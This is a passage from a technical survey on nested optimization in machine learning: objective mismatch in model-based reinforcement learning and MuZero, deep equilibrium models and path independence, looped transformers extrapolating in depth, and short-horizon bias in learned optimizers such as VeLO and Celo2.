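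A network can also keep learning after conditions change. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) develops methods for data whose distribution shifts over time. In simulations, these methods outperformed online versions of accuracy-based training and of Elmachtoub and Grigas's method. However, a network that learns this way may make bad decisions before it adapts.

### Planning with a learned model

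In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of how its environment responds to actions, then searches for the actions that the model predicts will earn the most reward. The model usually learns only to predict what happens next, so its training loss does not measure how well the agent performs. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem and measured it on simulated tasks.

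"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" reports experiments with 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a running robot. On test data covering the whole range of situations, a model's accuracy had no clear relationship with the reward it earned. The paper also describes a search for small changes to the last layer of one cart model, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower its reward without making it less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy on the model's usual data improved slightly.

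For the better cart models, reward peaked during training and then declined while the accuracy measure was still slowly improving. Researchers have rarely observed such a mismatch as it widens, although here the reward was never part of the training loss. Giving more weight to data near the best trajectory helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Researchers can also train the model through the planner, which is one purpose of the differentiable cross-entropy method in the previous section.

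MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari video games, trains its model in a way that is closer to decision-focused learning. Its designers supplied a tree search, and training produces the model the search uses. The model learns to predict rewards, the value of positions and the moves the search will favour, but not what the next screen or board will look like. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as deliberately misspecified, because it can be wrong about observations as long as it is right about values.

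He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's learned model predicts values accurately. They trained 80 agents on the cart task, a lunar landing game and the Atari game Breakout, and compared the rewards each model predicted for sequences of actions with the actual rewards. For an agent's own behaviour, predictions one or a few steps ahead were accurate, but errors grew with the number of steps. Predictions were also worse for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In the cart and landing tasks, models from early in training misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later, so a search using such a model may fail to find those policies.

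Normally, a learned policy steers MuZero's search towards promising actions. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in the landing game and Breakout, while unguided search with a perfect model did much better. The learned policy therefore seems both to save time and to keep the search among actions that the model can evaluate. He and colleagues tested agents from many stages of training, but the situations the agents encountered also changed, so error sizes at different stages are not directly comparable and do not establish drift.

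More data might not fully solve the problem. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) showed that MuZero-style losses, as normally used, do not always lead to the correct model and value function, and proposed corrections.

An imperfect model can still support good play. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) also found that the model became less accurate over longer simulations, but that planning corrected enough of the errors for MuZero to perform well. The two studies are compatible because He and colleagues deliberately used free search to go outside the region where the model was reliable. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly argues that a mismatch between model and policy is often acceptable for a single task but critical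 to fix when the environment changes.

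## Deep equilibrium models and the effect of solving for longer

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) has an inner equation where the networks of the previous sections had an inner objective. Its designers choose a single layer f, and the network computes a state z that this layer leaves unchanged for the given input x:

$$z^* = f(z^*; x, \theta).$$

*Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) starts from language models that apply the same layer repeatedly. In these models, each repetition tended to change the state less than the one before, as if the state were approaching a limit, so the paper solves for that limit directly.

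Their solver starts at z = 0 and looks for a point where g(z) = f(z; x, θ) − z is zero. They used Broyden's method, which usually takes fewer steps than repeating the layer. In one dimension, this method draws a straight line through the last two values of g and moves to the point where the line crosses zero. In many dimensions, it keeps a running estimate of how g changes with z and corrects the estimate after every step. The solver stops when g is small enough or when it reaches a step limit.

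Training uses implicit differentiation, which avoids storing the solver's steps. On a large collection of Wikipedia text, a DEQ built from a 70-layer network had a perplexity of 29.0, compared with 29.2 for the original. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word.) The DEQ used 3.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 24.7, but took 2.4 times as long to train.

Bai and colleagues also found that the solver needed gradually more steps as training went on. They suggest that training makes the layer respond more strongly to its own state, which makes the equation harder to solve. This fits the growing residual that Bai, Koltun and Kolter measured two years later. A solver with no step limit can keep the solution gap closed by taking more steps, but with a fixed limit the gap widens.

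### Equilibria with and without an objective

Any equation can be rewritten as a minimization problem. For the fixed-point equation f(z) = z, the function ½‖f(z) − z‖² is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else. But this objective measures only how closely z satisfies the equation, and it provides no other basis for preferring one kind of state to another.

A fixed point can minimize something more informative if the layer is a gradient step on some function E, so that f(z) = z − η∇E(z). The derivatives of f with respect to z must then form a symmetric matrix, because the matrix of derivatives of a gradient is symmetric. The layer f(z) = ½Rz + x, where z is a point in the plane and R rotates it by a quarter turn, doesn't meet this condition. It has exactly one fixed point, and each application of the layer halves the distance to it. But the state spirals inwards and the matrix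 ½R is not symmetric, so the layer is not a gradient step on any function.

Layers with an activation function need a slightly different argument. Suppose the equation is z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where W and U are matrices and σ acts on each entry separately. Many common activation functions are proximal operators, meaning that σ(r) is the number u that minimizes ½(u − r)² + φ(u) for some convex function φ. Soft-thresholding, from the section on sparse coding, is one example. Another is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its φ is zero for u ≥ 0 and infinite for negative u. If W is symmetric and its eigenvalues are all below 1, the fixed point is the unique minimizer of

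$$\tfrac12 z^\top (I-W)z - (Ux+b)^\top z + \sum_i \varphi(z_i).$$

With ReLU, this is a quadratic program with the constraint z ≥ 0, which an OptNet layer could also solve. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) uses proximal operators in the same way to connect a class of equilibrium networks to strongly convex problems, and infers from this connection that a solution exists.

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, guarantee a unique fixed point under a weaker condition. They build W so that zᵀ(I − W)z is at least m‖z‖² for some positive m. Standard splitting methods, which alternate between the linear part and the activation, can then find the fixed point. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) notes that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. W need not be symmetric. For example, ½R meets the condition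 with m = 1, because R is a quarter turn and so zᵀRz is zero. A monotone network can therefore have a unique, easily computed fixed point without an objective of the kind above.

Designers can also deliberately build an objective into the model. *Optimization Induced Equilibrium Networks* (2021) takes a layer with many fixed points and mixes a small gradient step on a convex regularizer into each application of the layer. As the gradient step's share shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches the layer's fixed point with the lowest regularizer value. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (2021) combines a DEQ's fixed-point equation with gradient descent on its input, so that one solver finds both the equilibrium and the input that best meets a goal, such as reproducing a target image.

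Ordinary DEQs have no such structure. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) notes that they are not generally guaranteed to have a fixed point, or to have only one. Both gaps still apply, with the fixed point replacing the inner minimizer and the residual f(z) − z indicating the solution gap.

### Extra steps on harder problems

If the fixed point is a good answer, solving for it more precisely should give a better result. *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Gilton, Ongie and Willett, 2021) applied DEQs to image reconstruction and suggested that users could choose how much computation to use at test time, trading accuracy against speed.

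Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, studied when extra steps help on problems harder than those in training. They trained networks to mark the route from start to finish in 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares, and to output, for each position in 10,000 strings of 32 bits, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Larger mazes and longer strings need more steps because each step carries information only a limited distance.

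They hypothesized that extra steps help a network that is path independent, meaning that for a given input it reaches the same limiting behaviour from any starting state. For example, the rule x ← (x + 1)/2 is path independent because it converges to 1 from any starting value, whereas the result of x ← x + 1 depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

The asymptotic alignment score measures path independence. The network first solves problems A and B from the usual start of zero. It then solves A again starting from B's solution, and B starting from A's. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two solutions to each problem. It is 1 if the two solutions point in the same direction, and lower if the starting point changed the solution's direction.

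Starting from another problem's solution might not be the hardest test, so Anil and colleagues also searched for starting states that would move the result as far as possible. They did this for 13×13 mazes and 64-bit strings:

| Network | Task | Score | Accuracy | Score after attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path dependent | Mazes | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Path independent | Mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
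| Path dependent | Strings | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Path independent | Strings | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The path-dependent maze network appears fairly competent from its usual starting point, but a bad enough starting point makes all its answers wrong. The search for bad starting points found none that changed the path-independent networks' answers.

Across networks with different depths, solvers and training settings, those with higher path-independence scores tended to be more accurate when the solver ran for a long time. Path-dependent networks got worse with extra steps even on problems of the training size. To test whether path independence was the cause, Anil and colleagues retrained twelve of the string networks. Starting the solver from random noise on half the training examples improved both the score and the accuracy, as did randomly varying the number of steps. Penalizing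 networks for reaching similar states from different starts lowered both. These experiments are better evidence than the correlation, although random starts and random step counts could also help for other reasons.

A path-independent network does not have to converge to a fixed point. One maze network reached 99.98% accuracy when the researchers repeated the layer and 99.97% when they used Broyden's method. Each run ended in its own repeating cycle of states instead of converging, but the network evidently produced nearly the same answers from both. A large residual is therefore a weak sign of poor performance, just as a large solution gap was in unrolled networks.

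### Extra steps on familiar problems

Ramzi and colleagues studied test problems from the same source as the training data, and there extra steps brought DEQs no clear benefit. Their theorem covers a simplified case in which the inner equation is linear apart from constant terms and the outer loss is a squared error. The solver repeats the step

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta K^\top (Bz_k + U\theta + c),$$

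where K, B and U are fixed matrices and c is a fixed vector. After N steps the output is

$$z_N = z_0 + K^\top E_N\,(U\theta + Bz_0 + c).$$

The matrix E_N depends on the number of steps but not on θ, and it is invertible once N is large enough.

Suppose θ can be chosen to make Uθ equal any vector, which is what Ramzi and colleagues mean by overparametrized. Then the bracket can take any value, and so can E_N times the bracket. The outputs that training can reach are z₀ plus anything Kᵀ can produce, and this set is the same for every N. Training with N steps picks the point in the set with the lowest training loss. Changing the number of steps afterward, with θ fixed, moves the output to another point in the same set, so it cannot lower the loss.

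When θ is less flexible, changing the number of steps can help, but Ramzi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain that doesn't depend on how many steps are added. If U is random and some further assumptions hold, the limit on the average gain shrinks to zero as the dimension of θ increases.

The two-step example from the first section is the smallest case. If we rescale it so that the right answer is 1, z starts at 0 and moves halfway to θ at each step, and training sets θ = 4/3. Running ten steps instead of two gives an output of 1.332 and raises the outer loss ½(z − 1)² from 0 to about 0.055.

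A small change removes the flexibility. Suppose z moves halfway to θ + x at each step, where x is both the input and the right answer, and the model is trained with two steps on the inputs 1 and −1. Its outputs are then ¾(θ + 1) and ¾(θ − 1). No single θ makes both correct, so training can't make up for the missing steps. The best compromise is θ = 0, which gives ¾ and −¾. Running more steps after training brings the outputs closer to 1 and −1, and the loss falls towards zero.

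Ramzi and colleagues checked their theory on existing DEQs for four tasks: predicting text, classifying photographs, labelling street scenes, and estimating motion between video frames. When the solver ran for longer than in training, the residual kept falling but performance stayed roughly flat. Performance on motion estimation varied more and showed no clear trend, getting slightly worse with a few extra steps and better with a very large number. Running fewer steps than in training almost always reduced performance. The photograph classifier had about 90% accuracy on its training data and 80% on test data, which the researchers take as a sign that it is close to overparametrized.

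The flat curves are a milder result than the scalar example, where extra steps make the answer clearly worse. Real DEQs take many more than two steps in training, so the movement remaining after the last step may be too small to affect the answer.

Meta-learning behaved more like the example with two conflicting inputs. In the methods Ramzi and colleagues tested, θ is a set of starting weights, and the inner steps adapt those weights to a new task. The same θ has to serve many tasks with conflicting demands. On a standard test of fitting sine waves, the error was lowest at far more inner steps than were used in training, but before full convergence. They also cite a speech system that its developers trained with 100 inner steps and tested with 10,000. Ramzi and colleagues then varied the amount of training data from 1 to 25 batches of tasks. The better the model could fit its training data,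 the less it gained from extra steps, as the theory predicts.

Ramzi and colleagues also re-examined the evidence from image reconstruction. Gilton and colleagues had shown that too few steps made the results worse, but not that extra steps made them better. They had also suggested that implicit differentiation makes a network less sensitive to the step count than unrolling does, but they had compared an unrolled network using 10 plain iterations with a DEQ using 50 iterations of a faster solver. When Ramzi and colleagues trained both kinds for 18 steps on small photographs, with ten random seeds each, the DEQ was no more stable than the unrolled network.

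### How both results can hold

Ramzi and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with Anil and colleagues to the difference in test problems. On a 25×25 maze, a solver that stops at the number of steps used in training may not have found the route yet, so it needs the extra steps. On a familiar problem, training has already made the output as good as it can at that number of steps.

Path independence does not protect against step-count overfitting. The scalar network is path independent, since it approaches 4/3 from every starting point, but the right answer is 1. Path independence makes the result of a long run predictable, but training still has to make that result correct. The maze data may have encouraged the network to learn a correct long-run result. Some 9×9 mazes have short routes that a network could find well before its last step, and to do well on those it had to keep its answer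 unchanged for the remaining steps.

Random starts can encourage it too. In the scalar network, a random start z₀ adds ¼z₀ to the output after two steps. If z₀ averages zero, the best θ is still 4/3, but the noise adds to the loss. If training can also adjust how far each step moves, it can remove this noise only by making the influence of z₀ shrink faster. If each step goes all the way to θ, the output is θ after any number of steps, and the best θ is 1.

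Anil and colleagues found an example of this in string networks trained for only five steps from mixed starts. The networks were far from converging during training and did poorly even on familiar problems, but their performance became perfect when the solver ran for much longer. This does not contradict the theorem, because their training loss at five steps had not reached its minimum.

### Looped transformers past their training depth

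The same question now matters in practice for language models. A looped transformer applies one block of layers several times, so running more loops at test time could in principle let the same model do more reasoning. In *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026), every model trained with a fixed number of loops performed best when tested with that number. A model trained with nine loops performed much worse with twelve.

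The number of loops the gradient passes through during training also matters. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, trained language models with five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% when training had backpropagated through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had backpropagated through only the last two. In the scalar example, both methods would reach the same solution because training can bring the outer loss to zero. A language model never reaches zero loss, so the two methods can reach different solutions. Full backpropagation can coordinate the five loops as a fixed sequence, whereas backpropagating through only the last two has to improve whatever state the earlier loops produce, which may push the block towards an update that still works on the sixth loop.

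In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly how extra loops first help and then hurt in a simplified transformer. The transformer has to decide which points of a network are connected, directly or through other points. Its input is a matrix P that describes one step of a random walk along the connections, and harder networks need longer walks. Each loop cubes the matrix, so after t loops the matrix shows where a walk of 3^t steps can end.

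Training with K loops does not produce exactly this calculation. The walk has not spread evenly by then, and the model can lower its squared error by blending its result with a uniform matrix, in which every point is equally linked to every other. If q is the weight on the walk and 1 − q the weight on the uniform matrix, the outer loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(q^2\delta + (1-q)^2\kappa\big), \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad q = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\delta}.$$

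δ is the error left in the walk after K loops, and κ is the average number of separate groups of points beyond the first. The blending is part of the repeated block, so its effect compounds with each loop. After T loops, the weight on the walk is q^((3^T − 1)/(3^K − 1)).

Suppose K = 3 and δ is a tenth of κ. The weight is 0.91 after three loops, 0.75 after four, 0.41 after five, 0.07 after six and 0.0003 after seven. By then almost none of the input is left, and the model classifies all points as connected. In one experiment, a model trained with three loops on chains of 4 points classified every pair correctly on chains of 16 points when it ran for six loops, but made mistakes with fewer or more loops. Training with more loops makes δ smaller and widens the useful range.

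This model receives the input only at the start, so nothing restores the information that blending removes. In a related result, Labovich (2026) proves in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that looped networks cannot have fixed points that depend strongly on the input unless they receive it again at each loop. Adding the input at each loop and normalizing the result reliably allows fixed points that are stable and still depend on the input. Labovich's small transformers for chess, Sudoku and bit strings performed broadly as predicted.

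Another approach is to run the model until it converges. The model in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) stops when its state has nearly stopped changing, so it runs more loops on harder problems. The paper tests it only on algorithmic puzzles, not natural language.

### An equilibrium that never left its starting point

A solver can also satisfy its equation exactly without taking a step, because every state is a fixed point if the layer returns its input state unchanged. Singh (2026), in *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization*, trained a DEQ that came very close to this.

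The network's layer is modeled on a mechanical system with friction, which is meant to keep the state stable. A separate small network computes the starting state from the input, and the final readout takes both the equilibrium and the input. Singh used two tasks, deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements and deciding whether one point in a small graph can be reached from another within a given number of steps.

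To find out what the solver contributed, Singh replaced the equilibrium with the starting state and changed nothing else. Accuracy did not change in any of the 18 runs on the reachability task, where the solver had typically moved the state by less than a millionth. On the logic task, accuracy also stayed the same in three of five runs and changed by 0.32 percentage points in a fourth. In the fifth, the solver diverged and the readout had adapted to its erratic output. A plain two-layer network did about as well as the DEQ on the logic task (90.4% accuracy versus 89.4%), and a network without a solver matched it on reachability.

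Setting the equilibrium to zero, a more common test, would have been misleading. When Singh did this, accuracy on the logic task fell by 38 to 44 points in the four runs that had not diverged. The drop does not show that the solver matters, because the equilibrium in those runs was a copy of the starting state, and deleting it also deleted information that the starting network had computed.

Singh first suspected a term in the layer that pulled the state back towards its start, but removing it made no difference. Training from noisy starts did not help either; the solver returned the noisy state, and the readout learned to ignore it. Singh attributes this to the readout being able to solve both tasks directly from the input, so a useful solver would have done little to reduce the training loss. The layer also barely changed the state at initialization, because its steps were small and its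 weights limited. On the reachability task, the state stayed at its start throughout training, so the solver was unused from the beginning rather than drifting into disuse.

The study covers one unusual design and two tasks. On the reachability task, Singh's code also blocked the gradient from reaching the starting network, which made learning harder than necessary. The results therefore do not suggest that other DEQs do no useful computation, and the maze networks of Anil and colleagues plainly did some. But the results do show that a tiny residual is not evidence of useful computation. The alignment score would have revealed the problem, because a network that copies its starting point gives a different result for each one.

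### Fixed points that are missing or wrong

Training for robustness can stop the solver from reaching a fixed point. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, trained DEQs on photographs that an attacker had altered slightly to cause mistakes. With 8 solver steps in the forward pass and 7 in the backward pass, the relative error, ‖f(z) − z‖ divided by ‖f(z)‖, stayed above 0.75 at every step, so the network had no usable equilibrium.

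Its accuracy was 78.24% on clean images and 79.97% on attacked ones. The attack failed to lower accuracy because it relied on implicit differentiation, whose formula holds only at a fixed point. Without a fixed point, the gradient was useless for choosing how to alter the images. When the researchers computed the gradient by unrolling a few steps instead, accuracy under attack fell to 37.07%. An attack that used no gradients reduced it to 5.95%.

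Allowing 18 forward and 20 backward steps in training restored the fixed point. Training with unrolled gradients also restored it, reducing the relative error to 0.04 with the original small number of steps. Whether the inner equation held thus depended on how the outer gradient was computed, although Ramzi and colleagues had found that this choice does not affect step-count overfitting.

The hierarchical reasoning model, a 2025 network for solving puzzles, applies the same module repeatedly to a hidden state, but training sends the gradient through only one application at a time. Its designers justified this shortcut by assuming that the state reaches a fixed point, where it stops changing, once the model has found the answer. Ren and Liu (2026) tested this assumption on Sudoku in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*

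On very hard puzzles like those in training, the model kept a correct answer once it found one. When Ren and Liu gave it nearly finished puzzles, with only one row or one cell missing, it often found the answer within a step or two and then replaced it with a wrong one, staying stable only about 75% of the time. Occasionally it failed to fill in a single missing cell. The training puzzles were all hard, so the model had little training in preserving a nearly complete grid. When Ren and Liu added a partly solved copy of each training puzzle, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on the hard test puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

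In other cases the model settled on a stable state that decoded to a wrong grid. Averaged over many puzzles, its loss fell smoothly from step to step, but on a single puzzle it usually stayed level for many steps and then dropped abruptly to zero, if it dropped at all. In an example that Ren and Liu mapped in detail, the state moved to the closer of two fixed points, one correct and one incorrect. This path dependence suggests trying several starting points. Ren and Liu had copies of the model saved at different times in training solve relabelled versions of each puzzle, and took a majority vote. Together with the partly solved puzzles, this raised accuracy to 96.9%.

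The wrong fixed points raise the possibility that the model has a hidden objective. Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in each row, column and box, a number that is zero only for a valid grid. In the example they mapped, the wrong fixed point was a shallow local minimum of this count, which had to rise slightly before it could fall to zero at the right answer. A procedure that lowered the count would get stuck in the same place. Ren and Liu consider it premature to conclude that the model runs such a procedure, and the evidence supports their caution. A network can reach a minimum of a function without using that function, and nearly correct grids tend to have few repeated digits however the network produces them. A stronger test would change the count without changing the rest of the puzzle and check whether the model's steps also changed.

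## Learned optimizers and the length of training they were trained on

A learned optimizer's inner objective is the training loss of another model, which a programmer has written down, whereas Ren and Liu could only guess at an objective behind their Sudoku model's steps. Training the optimizer itself, usually called meta-training, shapes only the steps. Meta-training uses runs of limited length, and steps that look best over a short run can be poor over a long one.

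### A small network in place of a formula

Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a step size, also called the learning rate. Adam, the standard optimizer for large networks, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced such formulas with a small network m that has a memory h:

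$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t, \qquad (g_t,\,h_{t+1}) = m\big(\nabla f(\theta_t),\, h_t;\, \phi\big).$$

Here f is the inner objective, θ are the weights of the model being trained, and φ are the parameters of the learned optimizer. The optimizer applies the same small network to each weight separately and keeps a separate memory for each, so it can train models of any size.

The outer objective, which this field calls the meta-loss, adds up f over a run of T steps and averages over training problems:

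$$L(\phi) = \operatorname{avg}_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t).$$

Andrychowicz and colleagues started with a meta-loss that counted only the final value of the objective f. This made meta-training inefficient because the earlier steps provided no signal of their own. Counting the value at every step fixes that but also rewards speed, so a rule that lowers f quickly and then stalls can score better than a slower rule that reaches a lower final value.

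"Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent" trained its optimizer on runs of 100 steps, backpropagating through 20 steps at a time. On a small network that classified handwritten digits, the learned optimizer beat tuned versions of Adam and other standard methods, and it stayed ahead when runs were extended to 200 steps. It also worked on networks with twice as many units or an extra layer, but it failed on networks that used ReLU instead of the sigmoid activation it was trained with.

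### Short-horizon bias

Training a useful network can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and meta-training may need thousands of such runs, so researchers use much shorter runs. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that short runs favour step sizes that are far too small. The bias depends on noise, which real training has because each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data.

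Two weights are enough to see it. Let the loss be ½(θ₁² + 0.01θ₂²), which is steep in θ₁ and nearly flat in θ₂, and let the gradient carry random noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. After one step of size η, the expected loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-\eta)^2\theta_1^2+\eta^2\big] + \tfrac12\cdot 0.01\,\big[(1-0.01\eta)^2\theta_2^2+\eta^2\big].$$

The separate η² terms are the cost of following the noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the step size that minimizes the expected next loss:

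$$\eta^* = \frac{\theta_1^2 + 0.0001\,\theta_2^2}{\theta_1^2 + 1.01 + 0.000001\,\theta_2^2}.$$

At the point (1, 10), this step size is about 0.50. Once θ₁ has fallen to 0.1, the step size is about 0.02, because little loss remains in the steep direction and a large step would mostly add noise there. But the loss in the flat direction is still 0.5, a hundred times the loss in the steep one. On average, each step multiplies θ₂ by 1 − 0.01η, so halving θ₂ takes about 3,500 steps at η = 0.02 and about 140 at η = 0.50.

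Starting from (0.1, 10), the expected loss develops as follows:

| Steps | Step size 0.02 | Step size 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.623 |
| 20 | 0.501 | 0.599 |
| 100 | 0.486 | 0.429 |
| 500 | 0.415 | 0.294 |

The larger step size raises the loss at first and gives a lower loss than 0.02 only after about 60 steps, so anyone who judged by the first 20 would choose 0.02. Taking large steps first and small ones later works better still. With 400 steps at 0.50 followed by 100 at 0.02, the expected loss ends at 0.135, because the small steps remove most of the noise in the steep direction.

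The bias requires both noise and unequal curvature. Wu and colleagues point out that on a quadratic loss without noise, choosing the best learning rate and momentum for the next step is also the best long-run policy. Momentum carries part of the previous step into the next. They prove a similar result for plain gradient descent with noise when every direction has the same curvature.

A simulation with 1,000 weights and 250 steps compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum. A schedule optimized for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed setting and 63.86 for choosing the best next step each time.

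They then fitted learning-rate schedules to a digit classifier. A schedule fitted to runs of 100 steps reduced the learning rate much faster than one fitted to 20,000 steps, with a decay exponent more than a hundred times as large. When both schedules ran for 20,000 steps, the 100-step schedule left a training loss more than a thousand times higher, though the classification errors differed less. In another test they adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, and the learning rate quickly fell to very small values whatever its starting point. Using the same batch of data for all five steps removed the noise from the comparison, but it made the learning rate so large that training became unstable.

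In some early trials, poor meta-optimization left the settings at values that happened to work well. Wu and colleagues warn against relying on such luck, because a better meta-optimizer would make the actual training worse.

### Meta-training that moved away from a good setting

In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) gave Adam a learning rate of 0.001, close to the best value for a small digit classifier, and let meta-training adjust only that number. They divided each 10,000-step run into segments and backpropagated through one segment at a time. With short segments, the learning rate fell and the average loss over the run rose. With segments of 1,000 steps or more, the learning rate rose and the loss fell.

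This is drift in the solution gap, measured throughout training. The meta-loss itself did not favour the change. A gradient computed over a short segment leaves out the effects a step has after the segment ends, and the sum of these gradients pointed against the true gradient. Meta-training therefore followed a systematically wrong estimate of the meta-loss gradient.

Longer segments can instead make the gradient explode. The derivative of the final loss with respect to the step size η contains a product of factors (I − ηH), one for each step, where H is the curvature matrix at that step. If these factors enlarge some direction by 10% each time, a hundred of them enlarge it by a factor of almost 14,000. Metz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a loss that has two valleys. A tiny change in momentum can change which valley the run ends in, so the meta-loss is nearly discontinuous, with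 enormous gradients at the jumps.

They averaged the meta-loss over small random changes to φ to smooth out the jumps. They estimated the smoothed gradient in two ways, by backpropagation and by evolution strategies, which only compares the losses of randomly changed versions of φ. The variances of the two estimates could differ by a factor of 10²⁰, so they gave more weight to the one with lower variance. They also lengthened the segments from 50 to 10,000 steps as meta-training went on. The resulting rule trained small image classifiers in less wall-clock time than tuned Adam.

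### VeLO and the limits of scale

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried a solution that required far more computation. They meta-trained one general-purpose optimizer on a wide variety of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning). They ran every inner training run to its end before computing a meta-gradient, and used the final training loss as the meta-loss. Most of the meta-training used runs of up to 20,000 steps, and a later phase used runs of up to 200,000.

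VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than sixteen times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, an elaborate variant of Adam. VeLO has no settings to tune, but it must be given the number of training steps in advance, which *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) lists as a caveat.

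VeLO uses the planned number of training steps. Its updates grow quickly at the start and shrink gradually later, a pattern that nobody programmed. The loss may level off or even rise in the middle of a run, then drop sharply just before the planned end. A researcher who checked the loss halfway could wrongly conclude that the optimizer was failing.

Away from the meta-training conditions, the performance deteriorated in several ways:

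- On a network that predicts properties of materials, VeLO was far better than the tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 steps or more it became worse than the baseline, and worse than its own shorter runs.
- VeLO did poorly when users extended a finished run. Metz and colleagues tested 620 tasks, splitting 20,000 steps between two runs. Simply carrying on past the planned end was the worst of four methods in 52% of cases. Changing the planned total to the combined length was the best in 49%.
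- Above roughly 500 million parameters, VeLO fell behind hand-designed optimizers. On a language model with 8 billion parameters it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step.
- When the task was to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk, VeLO earned much less reward than Adam with one learning method. With another, the robot learned only to stand still.

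VeLO took the run length as an input and was meta-trained on many different lengths, but this helped only for lengths roughly within the range used in meta-training. The extended runs also involved partly trained weights, whereas every meta-training run had started from random weights. VeLO did badly when started from partly trained weights, even when another optimizer had produced them.

### Successors that leave the step size to the user

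Later designs mostly limited what the learned part does. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, worked out when training on a noisy quadratic is stable and used the analysis to redesign a learned optimizer. The new version trained better and handled tasks far from its meta-training set. *Celo* (2025) cut meta-training to 24 GPU-hours but still learned a step-size schedule along with the update rule. *Celo2* attributes Celo's failure on large tasks to that schedule.

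Celo2 removes the step size from meta-training. The learned network produces a direction for the update, a fixed formula rescales it to a standard size, and the user chooses the learning rate and how it falls over the run. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four classification tasks with tiny images, with runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. The finished rule trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps as VeLO. It also remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the size of the networks in meta-training.

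The rescaling helped only when it was present during meta-training. On a small language model, it then lowered the loss from 3.961 to 3.812, but adding it only after meta-training raised the loss to 3.992. Randomly rescaling the weights of the practice networks, to imitate a wider range of tasks, had a larger effect, and without it the loss was 4.417.

Short-horizon bias mainly corrupts the choice of step size, so leaving that choice to the user probably explains much of the improvement over longer runs. This also makes the comparison with VeLO uneven, because the Celo2 experiments used the best of seven learning rates on each task, while VeLO set its own step sizes in a single run.

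Two other lines of work address model size and run length separately. μLO (Thérien and colleagues, 2024) adjusts initial weights and updates according to a network's width, so that an update rule learned on narrow networks carries over to wide ones. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) addresses run length. It argues that meta-training wastes effort on early steps because every practice run starts from random weights. Its method, ELO, saves each run's state at its lowest loss and starts 80% of new runs from a saved state.

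On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because the rule was trained on the difficult late stages before it had learned to take reliable steps. Huang and colleagues first trained it to imitate a hand-designed optimizer, either Adam or the more recent Muon, and gradually let it take over. With both changes, a simple older learned optimizer improved from 32.1% to 75.2% accuracy on a large image-classification task, compared with 74.0% for AdamW, a common version of Adam. Celo2 improved only from 75.9% to 76.4%. Imitation alone greatly improved the older optimizer, and the saved states added an advantage that grew later in the run. Muon still had the lowest loss on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules transfer less well between model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

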